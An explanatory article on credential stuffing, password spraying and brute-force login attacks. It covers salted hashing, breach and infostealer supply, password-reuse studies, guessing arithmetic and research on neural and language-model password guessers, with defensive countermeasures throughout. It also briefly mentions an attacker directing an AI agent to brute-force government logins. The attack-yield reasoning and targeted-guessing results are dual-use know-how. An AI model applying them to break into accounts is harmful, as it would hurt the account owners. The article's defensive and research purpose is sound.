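# Credential stuffing, password spraying and brute-force attacks, and what language models add to them

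## What the three attacks are

Credential stuffing, password spraying and brute-force attacks are three ways of breaking into accounts by trying passwords. In a brute-force attack, the attacker tries many passwords against one account. In password spraying, the attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. In credential stuffing, the attacker takes username and password pairs leaked from one site and tries them on others. A credential is whatever proves who is logging in, usually a username and password but sometimes a key or token. None of the three attacks requires a flaw in the site's software. The attacker uses the normal login and gets in by guessing the password or already having it from a leak.

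These attacks are older than today's AI systems and were never very hard. *CAPEC-600*, the entry on credential stuffing in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, rates the skill required as low. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a language model than with the other means available, and attacks that require little skill leave less room for it. Attackers have nevertheless begun to try using language models. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps itself. *Brute Force* (2017), an entry that MITRE still updates in another of its catalogues, ATT&CK, lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker told an AI agent to attempt brute-force logins.

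### What happens at a login

A site that handles passwords properly stores a hash of each one, the output of a one-way scrambling function, instead of the password itself. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a hash function as one that turns input of any length into output of a fixed length, and adds that nobody should be able to work back from a given output to an input that produces it.

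When someone registers, the site generates a random value called a salt, runs the salt and the password through the hash function together, and stores the salt and the resulting hash beside the username. At each login, the site hashes the submitted password with the stored salt and logs the user in if the two hashes match. This check tests only the password, so the outcome is the same whether the account's owner typed it or a remote program submitted it.

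A site that responds to a failed login with "no such account" lets outsiders find out which usernames exist, and an attacker needs usernames before guessing passwords. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on securing web applications, advises sites in its *Authentication Cheat Sheet* to return the same error message whether the username or the password was wrong.

Salting and hashing protect passwords after a thief has copied the file of hashes, but they don't stop guessing at the login page. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, requires both. The salt gives two customers with the same password different hashes, so the thief has to attack each account separately and cannot use tables of hashes computed in advance. NIST also calls for a hashing function with an adjustable amount of computation, which slows every guess.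 If one hash takes a tenth of a second, a person logging in will not notice, but a thief testing a million guesses against one account, one after another on the same machine, needs about 28 hours. NIST further recommends mixing in a secret key stored apart from the hashes, which makes brute force against the stolen file impractical as long as the key stays secret.

Password guessing can be online or offline. In online guessing, the attacker submits each guess to a live login service, which can count failures and refuse further attempts. NIST requires sites to limit failed attempts on each account. In offline guessing, the attacker already has the file of password hashes and can test guesses against it on their own machines, with no service to limit the attempts. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* states that attackers can compute many billions of hashes per second, and concludes that a password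 must be orders of magnitude more complex to survive offline guessing than online guessing alone.

A login service that accepted ten wrong guesses an hour on an account would allow 87,600 in a year. An attacker with the stolen file, computing ten billion hashes a second, could make that many guesses in about nine microseconds. With the slow hash from the example above, they would take nearly two and a half hours, which is much slower but still far faster than guessing through the login service.

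MITRE notes that attackers can use a password recovered from a stolen hash to log in wherever the account has access. If the owner reused the password on other sites, attackers can also use the recovered username and password for credential stuffing.

### How the attacks differ

In a brute-force attack, as OWASP defines it, the attacker tests multiple passwords "from a dictionary or other source" against a single account. The attacker tries likely passwords first and succeeds if one works before the site stops accepting attempts. Some descriptions, like the name itself, suggest trying every possible combination of characters. *What is credential stuffing?*, from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, describes guessing with random characters, sometimes combined with common passwords. OWASP's definition is closer to practice, because trying every combination against a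 live login service that counts failures is hopeless for any password of reasonable length.

Password spraying reverses this. The attacker picks a password that someone has almost certainly chosen and tries it on many accounts. OWASP's *OAT-007 Credential Cracking* lists "reverse brute force attack" among the other names for password guessing, and the term describes spraying well. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020) explains that spraying helps avoid lockouts, since many wrong passwords on one account would normally lock it, while one wrong password on each of a thousand accounts may lock none of them. The drawback is that the attacker cannot choose the victim, so spraying suits someone who wants any account at a company but is little use for getting into a particular one, such as the finance director's.

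In credential stuffing, the attacker already has a specific password to try for each username. OWASP's *Credential stuffing* defines the attack as the automated entry of stolen username and password pairs into website login forms. The pairs come from phishing or a breach elsewhere, and they work because many people reuse passwords across accounts.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Attempts each account receives | Habit it exploits |
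|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | A username and a supply of likely passwords | Many | Choosing a password that others can guess |
| Password spraying | Many usernames and a few common passwords | One or a few | Choosing the same password as many other people |
| Credential stuffing | Username and password pairs leaked from another site | Usually one | Using the same password on several sites |

An imaginary online shop has three customers. Amira's password is one of the most common in the world. Ben's is his dog's name followed by a number. Carla's is a long random string, but she also uses it on a hiking forum that stored its passwords unhashed and has had a breach.

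A brute-force attack on Ben's account might take hundreds of guesses to reach a dog's name followed by the right number. If the shop blocks attempts after ten, Ben is probably safe, but Amira would not be, because her password would be among the first few guesses. An attacker could keep guessing indefinitely without finding Carla's password.

Now the attacker sprays one very common password across all three accounts. It opens Amira's account, while Ben's and Carla's each show a single failed login, as they would after a typing mistake.

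In credential stuffing, the attacker uses the list from the hiking forum. Amira never joined the forum, so the attacker doesn't try her account. Ben joined with a different password, so the attempt on his account fails. Carla used the same password on both sites, so her account opens immediately. She has by far the strongest password, yet she is the only customer who loses her account this way. Cloudflare likewise notes that a strong password gives no protection once it has leaked from another site where its owner also used it.

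If a thief stole the shop's own file of hashes, offline guessing would soon recover Amira's password and, with somewhat more work, Ben's, but not Carla's. One attack can also lead to another, as MITRE's *CAPEC-565* notes of password spraying. Once the attacker knows that Amira's password works at the shop, they can try the same username and password on her email or bank account.

### Whether stuffing counts as brute force

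Specialists disagree about whether credential stuffing is a kind of brute-force attack, and OWASP and MITRE have each published both answers. OWASP's page on credential stuffing calls it a subset of brute force. *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing*, an entry in OWASP's list of automated threats, excludes it from brute force because stuffing "does not involve any brute-forcing or guessing of values". OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* lists the three attacks side by side without classifying one under another. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists credential stuffing as one of four kinds of brute force, along with password guessing, password cracking (its name for offline guessing) and password spraying. MITRE's CAPEC catalogue describes stuffing as "not technically a brute force attack" and places it under the use of known credentials, but keeps spraying under brute force.

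Credential stuffing can be separated from the other two attacks because the attacker already has a password and is not searching for one, so the length and unpredictability that make a search fail have no effect. The case for grouping all three seems to rest on what the login service receives, which is a stream of automated attempts, most of which fail. MITRE also recommends much the same measures against each attack. A stuffing attacker also makes a guess, but about the owner's habits rather than the password's characters. The attacker knows the password for the hiking forum and guesses that the owner uses it at the shop too.

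The line between credential stuffing and brute force is even less clear when several sites have leaked passwords for the same person. CAPEC notes that an attacker who tries several of someone's past passwords is in effect using brute force with a very short list. This probably explains another difference between the catalogues. CAPEC says that lockouts are generally not a concern in credential stuffing, while MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020) calls the method risky because it can cause numerous failed logins and lockouts. One attempt on an account will rarely lock it, but several may, depending on how strict the organisation's lockout policy is.

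Separating credential stuffing from guessing is more useful to defenders, because choosing a stronger password helps against guessing but not against stuffing. But "brute force" is often used for both, so a figure for "brute-force attacks" may include stuffing and should be checked for this before it is compared with another.

The term "credential stuffing" appears to come from the US Department of Defense. Dark Reading's *5 Tips for Fighting Credential Stuffing Attacks* (2020) says that Sumit Agarwal takes credit for coining it. Agarwal was a deputy assistant secretary of defense in 2011 when he noticed that attackers on public-facing military websites were using usernames and passwords stolen from other sites. Dark Reading describes this as a pattern of brute-force attack. SecurityWeek also credits Agarwal with the term, and he later co-founded the security company Shape Security. OWASP's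 other names for the practice include "account checking", "login stuffing" and "password list attack".

### What attackers do with a working login

Attackers on consumer sites usually want money. OWASP's list of their next steps begins with draining the account's stored value or making purchases with it. They may also read card numbers, private messages and documents in the account, or send spam and phishing messages in the owner's name. They can also sell the login, because a buyer doesn't have to test a username and password already confirmed to work on a particular site. The person who breaks into an account may therefore not be the person who misuses it.

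An employee's login is valuable for a different reason, because it can be a way into the organisation's network. Whoever holds it can do anything the employee has permission to do. MITRE describes attackers using brute force on the services that staff use to connect from outside, then guessing more passwords from inside the network, using what they have learned there. Both ordinary criminals and groups that work for governments use these methods. CAPEC cites APT33, an Iranian group that carried out password spraying against an average of 2,000 organisations a month in 2019, with upwards of 10 million login attempts a day. Most of the attacks targeted companies that make, supply or maintain industrial control equipment.

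## Where attackers get usernames and passwords

Credential stuffing depends on stolen passwords. Most come from website breaches or from computers infected with infostealers, malware that copies the passwords and login sessions saved in the browser. Others come from phishing pages, which imitate a real login page and record what people type. Thieves often sell or share what they take, so attackers don't have to steal passwords themselves.

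### Site breaches and merged lists

*Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured this supply from March 2016 to March 2017. The team, most of whom worked at Google, collected 3,785 leaks containing 1.92 billion usernames and passwords. They also counted 12.4 million potential victims of phishing and 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers, malware that records typing. They describe all these figures as lower bounds.

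A few very large leaks contained most of the credentials. The 258 leaks that the researchers found on closed criminal forums held 94% of them. Of the leaks they found in public places online, 86% held fewer than 10,000 credentials each.

The number of usable passwords a breach yields depends partly on how the site stored them. Thomas and colleagues obtained readable passwords for 76% of their records, either because the leak listed them in plain text or because the site had used an unsalted hash that the researchers could match against known passwords.

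Leaks that thieves first sell privately tend to circulate for free later, and anyone who has several can merge them. The researchers could not trace four of their twenty largest files to a particular site, including the biggest, which held 559 million credentials. These files could be merged lists or the result of unreported breaches. Merging adds no new passwords, but it can put several of a person's old passwords in one list.

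### Infostealers

An infostealer takes far fewer passwords at a time than a large breach, but the passwords it takes are more useful. Hashing by the site doesn't protect them, because the browser has to be able to fill in the real password, and the malware copies that. The browser also stores the site's address with each password, so the thief knows where it works and doesn't need the owner to have reused it.

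Infostealers also copy session tokens, which a site gives the browser after a login to keep the user logged in. Microsoft (2025) points out in its *Digital Defense Report* that a thief with a token doesn't need the password. While the token remains valid, the thief can skip the login page and doesn't need any of the three attacks described here.

The security company Flashpoint recorded 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, 27% more than in the previous six months, and put the number of stolen credentials at 1.7 billion (Muncaster, 2026, *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*). Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes a market in which developers rent out ready-made infostealers, so people can spread the malware without knowing how to write it.

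This market has proved hard to shut down. Between mid-March and mid-May 2025, Microsoft found that year's most common infostealer on about 268,000 Windows devices in the 20 worst-affected countries, led by India and Russia. The company carried out a global operation against the malware that May, but a year later Flashpoint still ranked it and its clones among the three most common.

### Access brokers

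Access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to other criminals. Microsoft describes a division of labour in which one group spreads infostealers, brokers sell the access that the stolen data provides, and a ransomware group buys it. Ransomware is malware that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The next edition of the report (Microsoft, 2026) again describes credential theft services, brokers and ransomware groups as parts of one criminal economy.

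Microsoft's 2025 edition takes its broker figures from the security company Intel 471, which identified 368 brokers in a year, with more than 4,000 victims in 131 countries. Brokers got in with a credential-based attack in 80% of cases and by exploiting a software flaw in 17%. The 80% figure combines brokers who guessed a password with those who used a stolen one, so it does not measure how much of their access came from stuffing or spraying.

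Four thousand victims is few compared with the billions of stolen credentials, most of which belong to ordinary consumer accounts. A broker sells tested access to a particular organisation, which is worth much more. According to Campus Technology's *Attackers Now Focus on Credential Theft to Access Systems* (2026), summarising a Cloudflare threat report, 54% of ransomware attacks originate from credential-stealing malware.

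### Why the totals mislead

News reports usually describe the supply of usernames and passwords with one very large number. An example from November 2026 is *Nearly two billion login credentials exposed in unsecured database* (Sandle, 2026). Thomas and colleagues assembled a collection about as large, and their analysis shows how much such a number can shrink.

The researchers removed duplicates from their 1.92 billion records, which left 1.48 billion different username and password pairs for 1.09 billion usernames. They then checked the leaked passwords against Google accounts, leaving out leaks with salted or encrypted passwords. About 751 million Google users appeared in the remaining leaks, and the leaked password was still correct for 51.8 million of them, or 6.9%. Some of the other passwords probably still worked on other sites, but the researchers did not test this.

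The drop is partly due to the age of the leaks. Many dated from 2012 to 2014, so users had had years to change their passwords. Old username and password pairs also reappear in each new merged list, so adding up yearly totals counts many of them more than once. When Microsoft looked up the usernames that attackers had targeted in password spraying, those that had leaked appeared in an average of three separate logs.

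Counts of credentials stolen by infostealers also don't show how many people were affected, because one person may have hundreds of saved logins. Flashpoint's figures of 1.7 billion credentials and 7.4 million infected devices work out at about 230 credentials per device. The number of devices is therefore a better guide to how many people lost passwords than the number of credentials.

### How often people reuse passwords

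Published estimates of password reuse run from about 7% to about half, largely because the studies count different things.

Das, Bonneau and colleagues (2014), in *The Tangled Web of Password Reuse*, compared 2006–2012 leaks from about ten sites. By matching email addresses, they found 6,077 people with leaked passwords from at least two sites. The passwords were identical in 43% of cases. In another 19%, one password contained the other, as when someone adds a digit to satisfy a site's rules. Credential stuffing succeeds only with an exact match, and nearly everyone in the sample had exactly two leaked passwords, so 43% is close to the chance that a password from one of these sites would have worked on another.

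They also asked 224 people at universities how they would choose a password for a new email account. 51% said they would reuse an existing one, and 26% said they would modify one. These answers describe what people expect to do with one imaginary account, and the respondents were mostly young and highly educated. If such people worry more about password security than the general public, as the researchers suspected, the survey understates reuse.

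Studies of larger collections of leaks still produced different estimates of password reuse. In *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (2017), Wang, Jan and colleagues examined 61.5 million passwords belonging to 28.8 million users of 107 services, and found that 38% of users had reused exactly the same password on different sites and 20% had used a modified version of one. Thomas and colleagues found password reuse for only 17% of 22 million email addresses that appeared in more than one of seven large leaks.

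The choice of sites probably explains more of the gap between 38% and 17% than sample size does, since both samples contain tens of millions of people. In Thomas and colleagues' comparison, most pairs of sites had reuse rates between 12% and 19%, but one pair reached 38%. Even people who reuse passwords seldom use the same one everywhere. Among addresses that appeared in at least three leaks, only 7.1% had reused a password at least twice.

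The 6.9% match with Google accounts is lower still because it measures only whether an old password from another site still opened one particular account, which is also what an attacker using the list would want to know. The figure probably understates reuse, since Google had already reset some passwords after earlier leaks and some of the usernames may have belonged to different people. People may also take more care with their email password than with others, so the rate at a shop or a forum may be higher.

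Passwords stolen by other means matched more often, at 11.9% for keyloggers and 24.8% for phishing. The researchers could not tell which site each one was for, so some matches may be Google passwords stolen directly, with no reuse involved.

More recent measurements come from live logins. Cloudflare offers sites a free check that compares submitted passwords with a database of more than 15 billion leaked records. In *Password reuse is rampant*, Radwan and Zejnilovic (2025) analysed the results for sites on the company's free plan between September and November 2024. They found that 41% of successful logins by people used a leaked password. The share was 52% when they included automated logins and failed attempts.

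These figures overstate the risk from credential stuffing because the analysis checked only whether the password had leaked, not whether it had leaked with the same username. Amira, the shop customer with the very common password, would count as using a leaked password even if no site had leaked hers, because thousands of strangers chose the same one and some of theirs have leaked. The analysis also counts logins, not people, so someone who logs in every day affects the figures more than someone who logs in once a month. It treats a login as successful if the site returned the standard "OK" status code, which some sites also return with a page rejecting the password.

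Campus Technology reports a newer Cloudflare figure, in which close to 50% of human logins matched leaked passwords. A growing database of leaked passwords will match more logins even if nobody changes their habits, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people reuse passwords more than they did in 2024.

### How many accounts a list can open

The expected yield of credential stuffing is the product of four numbers:

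accounts opened = pairs tried × share with an account at the site × share reused unchanged × share not stopped by a defence

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000,000 pairs at a shop. If one in ten of the people on the list has an account there, 100,000 pairs remain. If one in five of those customers used the same password at the shop, 20,000 pairs are correct. If the shop's defences stop nine out of ten correct logins, the attacker opens 2,000 accounts:

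1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2,000

These figures are invented, but they show how an attack that fails 99.8% of the time can still harm thousands of people. The result depends heavily on the estimate of reuse. If the rate were 6.9%, as in the Google test, instead of 20%, the attacker would open 690 accounts instead of 2,000. Duplicates matter less. If the list had the same share of duplicates as the collection that Thomas and colleagues assembled, a million records would hold about 772,000 different pairs, and the attacker would open about 1,540 accounts.

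Different defences lower different factors:

| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Pairs tried | Slow, salted hashing at the site that suffers the breach; rate limiting and detection of automated logins at the site under attack |
| Share with an account at the site | Closing accounts that nobody uses |
| Share reused unchanged | Password managers that create a different password for each site; breached-password checks; password resets after a leak; passkeys, which leave no password to reuse |
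| Share not stopped by a defence | Second factors; extra checks on logins from unfamiliar devices or places |

A site has little control over how many of its customers appear on a leaked list, but it can make it harder for an attacker to pick them out by showing the same error message whether or not an account exists, as OWASP advises.

The last factor matters because a correct password does not always get an attacker in. Google asks for further proof when a login doesn't fit the user's usual devices and locations. Thomas and colleagues found that, compared with a random Google account, the odds of hijacking were about 12 times as high for accounts whose correct password had leaked in a breach, and more than 460 times as high for accounts whose correct password had been phished. The researchers attribute part of this difference to phishing pages that also collect other details about the victim.

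Each share has to describe the people who remain at that step, not all of the site's customers. Suppose half of a shop's customers use a second factor, but only a quarter of those who reuse passwords do. The second factor then stops a quarter of the correct logins, and a shop that assumed half would underestimate its losses. A shop could easily make this error, because people who avoid reusing passwords may well be more likely to use a second factor.

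When a password stolen by an infostealer is recorded with the shop's name, the second and third factors are close to one, because the owner almost certainly has an account there and the password was correct when the malware copied it. Until the owner changes the password, the shop has to rely on limiting attempts and on whatever it asks for besides the password.

An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying more pairs. If the shop in the example improved its defences so that only one correct login in a hundred succeeded, a million pairs would open 200 accounts, but ten million similar pairs would bring the total back to 2,000. Lists of that size are available, so the number of pairs an attacker can try depends largely on how many attempts the shop accepts.

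## How passwords are guessed, and how well language models guess them

Guessing works because people tend to choose the same passwords. If everyone picked at random from a very large set, every guess would be equally unlikely to succeed, and password spraying would open almost no accounts.

### What a few guesses can open

Rank the passwords at a site by popularity. Let p1 be the share of accounts that use the most common one, p2 the share that use the next, and so on. An attacker who makes k guesses on every account does best by trying the k most common passwords, which open this share of accounts:

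λk = p1 + p2 + … + pk

An attacker who sprays N accounts can therefore expect to get into N × λk of them, if the login service doesn't block any attempts and requires only a password.

In an invented example, the five most common passwords at a company are used on 0.8%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% of accounts, so λ1 is 0.8% and λ5 is 1.8%. If the company has 20,000 accounts, one guess on each opens about 160 of them, and five guesses on each open about 360. The fifth guess takes another 20,000 attempts and adds only 20 accounts, so an attacker with many accounts to try has little reason to go far down the list.

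A smaller company is not much safer. If each of its 500 accounts has the same 0.8% chance of using the guessed password, trying that password on all of them opens four on average. If employees choose their passwords independently, the chance of opening at least one account is 1 − 0.992^500, or about 98%. The chance of opening a particular account, such as the finance director's, is 0.8%.

In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau (2012) measured how unevenly Yahoo users' password choices were distributed. With the company's cooperation, he gathered data on more than 69 million users who logged in during 48 hours in May 2011. His software hashed each password together with a secret value that nobody kept, so he could count how many people shared a password without learning what it was.

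The most common password accounted for 1.08% of users. Bonneau gives most of his other results in bits, meaning the length of a random key that would resist the same attack equally well. For k guesses the conversion is

bits = log2(k / λk)

He measured 9.1 bits at ten guesses, which makes λ10 equal to 10 / 2^9.1, or about 1.8%. His rule of thumb for engineers, that ten guesses open around 1% of accounts, rounds the 9.1 bits up to 10. Converting his other figures in the same way gives a picture of how quickly the returns fall:

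| Guesses per account | Share of Yahoo accounts opened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% |
| 10 | About 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% (English-speaking users only) |
| About 55,000 | 25% |
| About 2.1 million | 50% |

The last row depends on a statistical model because 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else in the sample had chosen, and it is hard to tell from simple counting how difficult those passwords are to guess.

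Bonneau looked for groups of users who chose strong passwords and found none. Ten guesses per account would have opened between about 0.5% and 5.5% of accounts, depending on the group. Users of Yahoo's shopping service, who had stored a payment card, avoided the most common passwords more often than others, so ten guesses would have opened about 0.7% of their accounts. But their passwords were no better than average against unlimited offline guessing.

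These measurements are 15 years old, and Yahoo placed few restrictions on passwords at the time. A site that blocks the most common passwords should have a lower λ10, though some users whose first choice is blocked will pick another fairly common one.

### Trying every combination

An attacker who knows nothing about people's habits can only try every combination. A password of eight lower-case letters has 26 possibilities for each letter, so there are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such passwords. Trying them all takes about 21 seconds offline at ten billion guesses a second, and about 5.7 million years online at 100 attempts a day. On average, the attacker finds a random password after trying half of them.

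The time an offline attack takes depends heavily on the password's length and the site's choice of hash function. Twelve random lower-case letters would take the same attacker about 110 days. If each hash took a tenth of a second, as in the earlier example of slow hashing, even eight letters would take one machine about 660 years.

But this arithmetic applies only to passwords chosen at random. At ten billion guesses a second, an attacker would need about a fifth of a millisecond per account to make the 2.1 million guesses that open half of the Yahoo accounts. With the slow hash, the same guesses would take two and a half days per account, which is slow for millions of accounts but easily manageable for one that matters. Bonneau concluded that no practical amount of slow hashing can save a large share of accounts once someone has the file.

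### How software learns which passwords to try first

Most research on password guessing is about which guesses to try first, because a good order saves so much work. The earliest programs used a list of words and a few rules for altering them, such as adding a digit. The Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988, got into some machines this way with a list of only 350 words. Rules still work well, but somebody has to write them.

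Statistical methods replace the handwritten rules with counts from leaked passwords. One kind learns which templates are common, such as a word followed by digits, and which words and digits people use to fill them. Another learns how often each character follows the few characters before it. Either way, the program can assign a probability to any string and try the most likely ones first.

A neural network, which learns patterns by adjusting a large number of internal values, can take account of everything typed so far and not just the last few characters. For a password made of characters c1 to cn, it multiplies one probability per character:

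P(password) = P(c1) × P(c2 given c1) × … × P(cn given c1 to cn−1)

Suppose a model gives each character of an eight-letter password a one-in-four chance, given the letters before it. The password's probability is then 1 in 4^8, or 1 in 65,536. If all 26 letters were equally likely at each step, it would be about 1 in 209 billion. This is why the password of Ben, the shop customer who used the dog's name and a number, is much easier to guess than its length suggests. Defenders use the same calculation to warn people who are choosing a weak password.

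Language models also predict text in this way, so researchers tried them on passwords. An earlier system, PassGAN, published in 2019, trains two networks against each other. One generates imitation passwords, and the other classifies passwords as real or imitation. PassGPT (Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj, 2023) uses the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and was trained from scratch on leaked passwords. It guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as methods of PassGAN's type.

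Newer neural password guessers have not always been better than older ones. Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*, rebuilt six neural guessers and tested them under the same conditions on eight leaks, using more than 15,000 hours of computing. With 500 million guesses at passwords leaked in 2009 from the gaming site RockYou, PassGAN found 12%, PassGPT found 49%, and a much simpler neural network from 2016 found 60%. The 2016 network also beat the other five on average across the eight leaks. A template method older than neural guessers came within a few percentage points of it on the two hardest leaks.

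The 60% reported by Corrias and colleagues is a share of distinct passwords that the model had not seen in training, not a share of accounts. Many real accounts use the same popular passwords, which an attacker would try first without any model. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing guessers but cannot go into the formula for λk.

Guessers also do much worse on passwords from a population they weren't trained on. The 2016 network guessed 46% of the passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, after training on other Taobao passwords, but only 19% after training on passwords from RockYou, most of whose users wrote in English.

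### What knowledge of ordinary language adds

PassGPT was trained only on passwords, whereas a general-purpose language model is trained on a great deal of ordinary text, which includes names, dates, song titles and football clubs that turn up in passwords. Whether that helps it guess passwords depends on what else it has learned.

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (*When Intelligence Fails*, October 2025) tested three small, freely available language models with no special training on passwords. They generated 20,000 imaginary people, each with a name, birth date, hobbies, favourite word, email address and password, and asked each model for ten guesses per person. The best model found 1.34% of the passwords, and the others found 0.64% and 0.57%. These scores were calculated ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. When the researchers required an exact match, the models found none. Five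 older methods found between 17.0% and 31.1%.

The gap is large, but the study shows less than its title suggests. Software generated both the people and their passwords, so methods that combine names and dates may have done well partly because the software had combined them in a similar way. The write-up also contradicts itself. The text gives 33.07% for a rule-based method that the table puts at 21.9%, and the conclusion names the lowest-scoring model as the best. Above all, two of the models had only about a billion parameters and the third was smaller still. They were far weaker than the leading chatbots of 2025, let alone those of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading model would guess.

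There is some evidence that chatbots pick up people's password habits. *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT wrote sets of 6,666 passwords, some matched real leaked ones. All of them followed a similar structure, though, and matching any one of many people's passwords is much easier than matching a particular person's.

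Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, tried combining the two kinds of knowledge. They started from a copy of GPT-2 that had already learned from about 40 gigabytes of web text, and then trained it further on RockYou passwords. They tested it on 2.4 million different passwords that it had not seen, none longer than ten characters. The table gives the share that each method found:

| Guesses | Rule-based program | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
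|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | Not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

With up to 100,000 guesses, PassGPT+ did no better than the rules. With a million it did slightly better, and with 100 million it found 16% more passwords than PassGPT. It also worked on newer data, finding 17.72% of passwords from a 2020 collection of leaks with 100 million guesses, after the researchers removed every password that also appeared in the RockYou leak.

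The researchers credit the gain to what GPT-2 had learned about language. This is plausible but not established, because PassGPT+ is also larger than PassGPT and went through its training passwords three times instead of once, and they did not test these changes separately. They ran each test only once, so the small differences at the top of the table may be chance. They also left out the 2016 network that beat PassGPT in the tests by Corrias and colleagues, so it is unclear whether PassGPT+ is the best guesser available or only matches an older one.

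### Guessing one person's password

The guessers described so far try the same passwords on everyone. A targeted guesser makes a separate list for each person, based on personal details or a password the person has used elsewhere. It estimates how likely the person is to have chosen a password given that information, rather than how common the password is at the site.

Language models have guessed passwords well after training on real data. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) adapted several freely available models to password guessing and tested them on 11 leaks. Given personal details such as a name and birthday, their system guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 attempts. By comparison, trying 1,000 of the most common passwords at Yahoo would have opened only 8% of English-speaking users' accounts.

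Most of that advantage comes from the personal details, not the language model. Zou and colleagues report that their system beat the best earlier method of the same kind by 15% to 46% in relative terms. If the earlier method opened 20 of every 100 accounts, theirs would open 23 to 29. The gain was smaller, at 6% to 14%, when the system had only an old password to work from, and less than 18% when it had no information about the person.

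Knowing one of a person's passwords helps a lot in guessing another, even without a general-purpose language model. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) studied people whose leaked passwords at two sites were different. Given one password, the program guessed the other within 100 attempts for 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-conscious ones. It learned from pairs of leaked passwords how people alter an old one, and it could look up similar alterations while guessing. These include keeping only the pattern, such as an animal and a number, and changing the animal. Its success rate was on average 18% higher, in relative terms, than those of the two best earlier programs.

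Researchers have been building targeted password-guessing programs since at least 2016. According to the blog Ride the Lightning, one early family of these programs found the passwords of 73% of ordinary users and 32% of security-conscious ones within 100 guesses when it had both personal details and an old password. This shows that targeted guessing was a serious threat before anyone applied large language models to it. Later programs with lower success rates are not necessarily worse, because the early ones had more information about each person and were tested on different data.

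This weakens the distinction between credential stuffing and guessing. If Ben's passwords for the hiking forum and the shop used the same dog's name with different numbers, stuffing would fail at the shop, but a targeted guesser might need only a few more attempts.

### Where better guessing matters

Security specialists often argue that better guessing matters offline but hardly at all online, where a site allows only a few attempts. The evidence supports this for guessers that try the same list on everyone, but not for those that tailor their guesses to each person.

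In an untargeted attack, no list of k passwords can open a larger share of accounts than λk, the share opened by the k most common passwords, whether a person or a program wrote the list. An attacker with a decent collection of leaks already has a fair idea of which passwords are most common. Bonneau tested poorly matched lists by trying 1,000 passwords that were common among speakers of one language on speakers of another. In the worst case, the attacker opened about a fifth as many accounts as with the ideal list. With Yahoo's overall list, the loss was never more than a factor of 2.2 for any language group, so a perfect guesser could open at most 2.2 times as many accounts.

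The number of attempts a site allows makes a much bigger difference. An attacker at Yahoo would have got into under 2% of accounts with ten guesses at each, and well over a quarter with a million. According to Ride the Lightning, a password needs to withstand about a million guesses to resist online attack, which is a sensible margin only if some sites don't cap attempts. Some probably don't, since *Pass2Edit* (2023), a paper on guessing altered passwords, reports that only 65% of top sites use rate limiting, lockouts or similar measures.

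Targeted guessing avoids the limit on success that comes from using one list for everybody. Its success rate of 12% to 32% within 100 attempts makes it dangerous at sites that allow that many. Such attacks once took too much work to carry out on many people at a time, but Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expect language models to change that.

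The imaginary shop from the previous section shows how much this could add to credential stuffing. There, 20,000 of the 100,000 customers on the attacker's list had reused their password, and the other 80,000 had a different one. If 25.4% of those could be guessed within 100 attempts, as in Li and Wang's tests, another 20,320 passwords would be exposed, roughly doubling the total. But stuffing needed only one attempt per account, or five for every correct password. The extra guessing could take up to eight million attempts, or almost 400 for every correct password, and each account would show a long run of failures. A shop that stops accepting attempts after ten failures would block nine-tenths of the guesses, but less than nine-tenths of the successful ones, because a good guesser tries the most likely passwords first.

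These success rates come from leaked files. Nobody in these studies tried to log in to a live service, where a second factor or a check on unfamiliar devices might have stopped even a correct guess. The attacker also needs each person's personal details or one of their old passwords, although leaks supply plenty of both.

Better guessing matters in offline attacks, but its benefit is easy to overstate. In tests of PassGPT+, increasing the number of guesses from ten million to 100 million raised its success rate from 5.66% to 22.53%. Switching from PassGPT to PassGPT+ at 100 million guesses added only about three percentage points. An attacker working on fast hashes can therefore gain more from making more guesses than from making better ones, as long as the program can generate them quickly enough. Language models generate guesses slowly, so Zou and colleagues had to build a smaller copy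 of their model, which produced them 11.5 times as fast.

Slow hashing limits how many guesses an attacker can make in a given time. At ten hashes a second, 100 million guesses against one account take nearly four months. A million take just over a day, and at about that point PassGPT+ begins to overtake the rules, guessing 0.78% of passwords to their 0.69%. A site that uses slow hashing therefore limits most attackers to a number of guesses at which the newest untargeted guessers offer little advantage. Targeted guessers are again the exception, since they need far fewer attempts.

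### Passwords written by chatbots

Language models may also create weak passwords when people ask chatbots to make one up. A model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, so its passwords may be easier to guess than random ones, even if they look strong because they mix capitals, digits and symbols in no obvious order.

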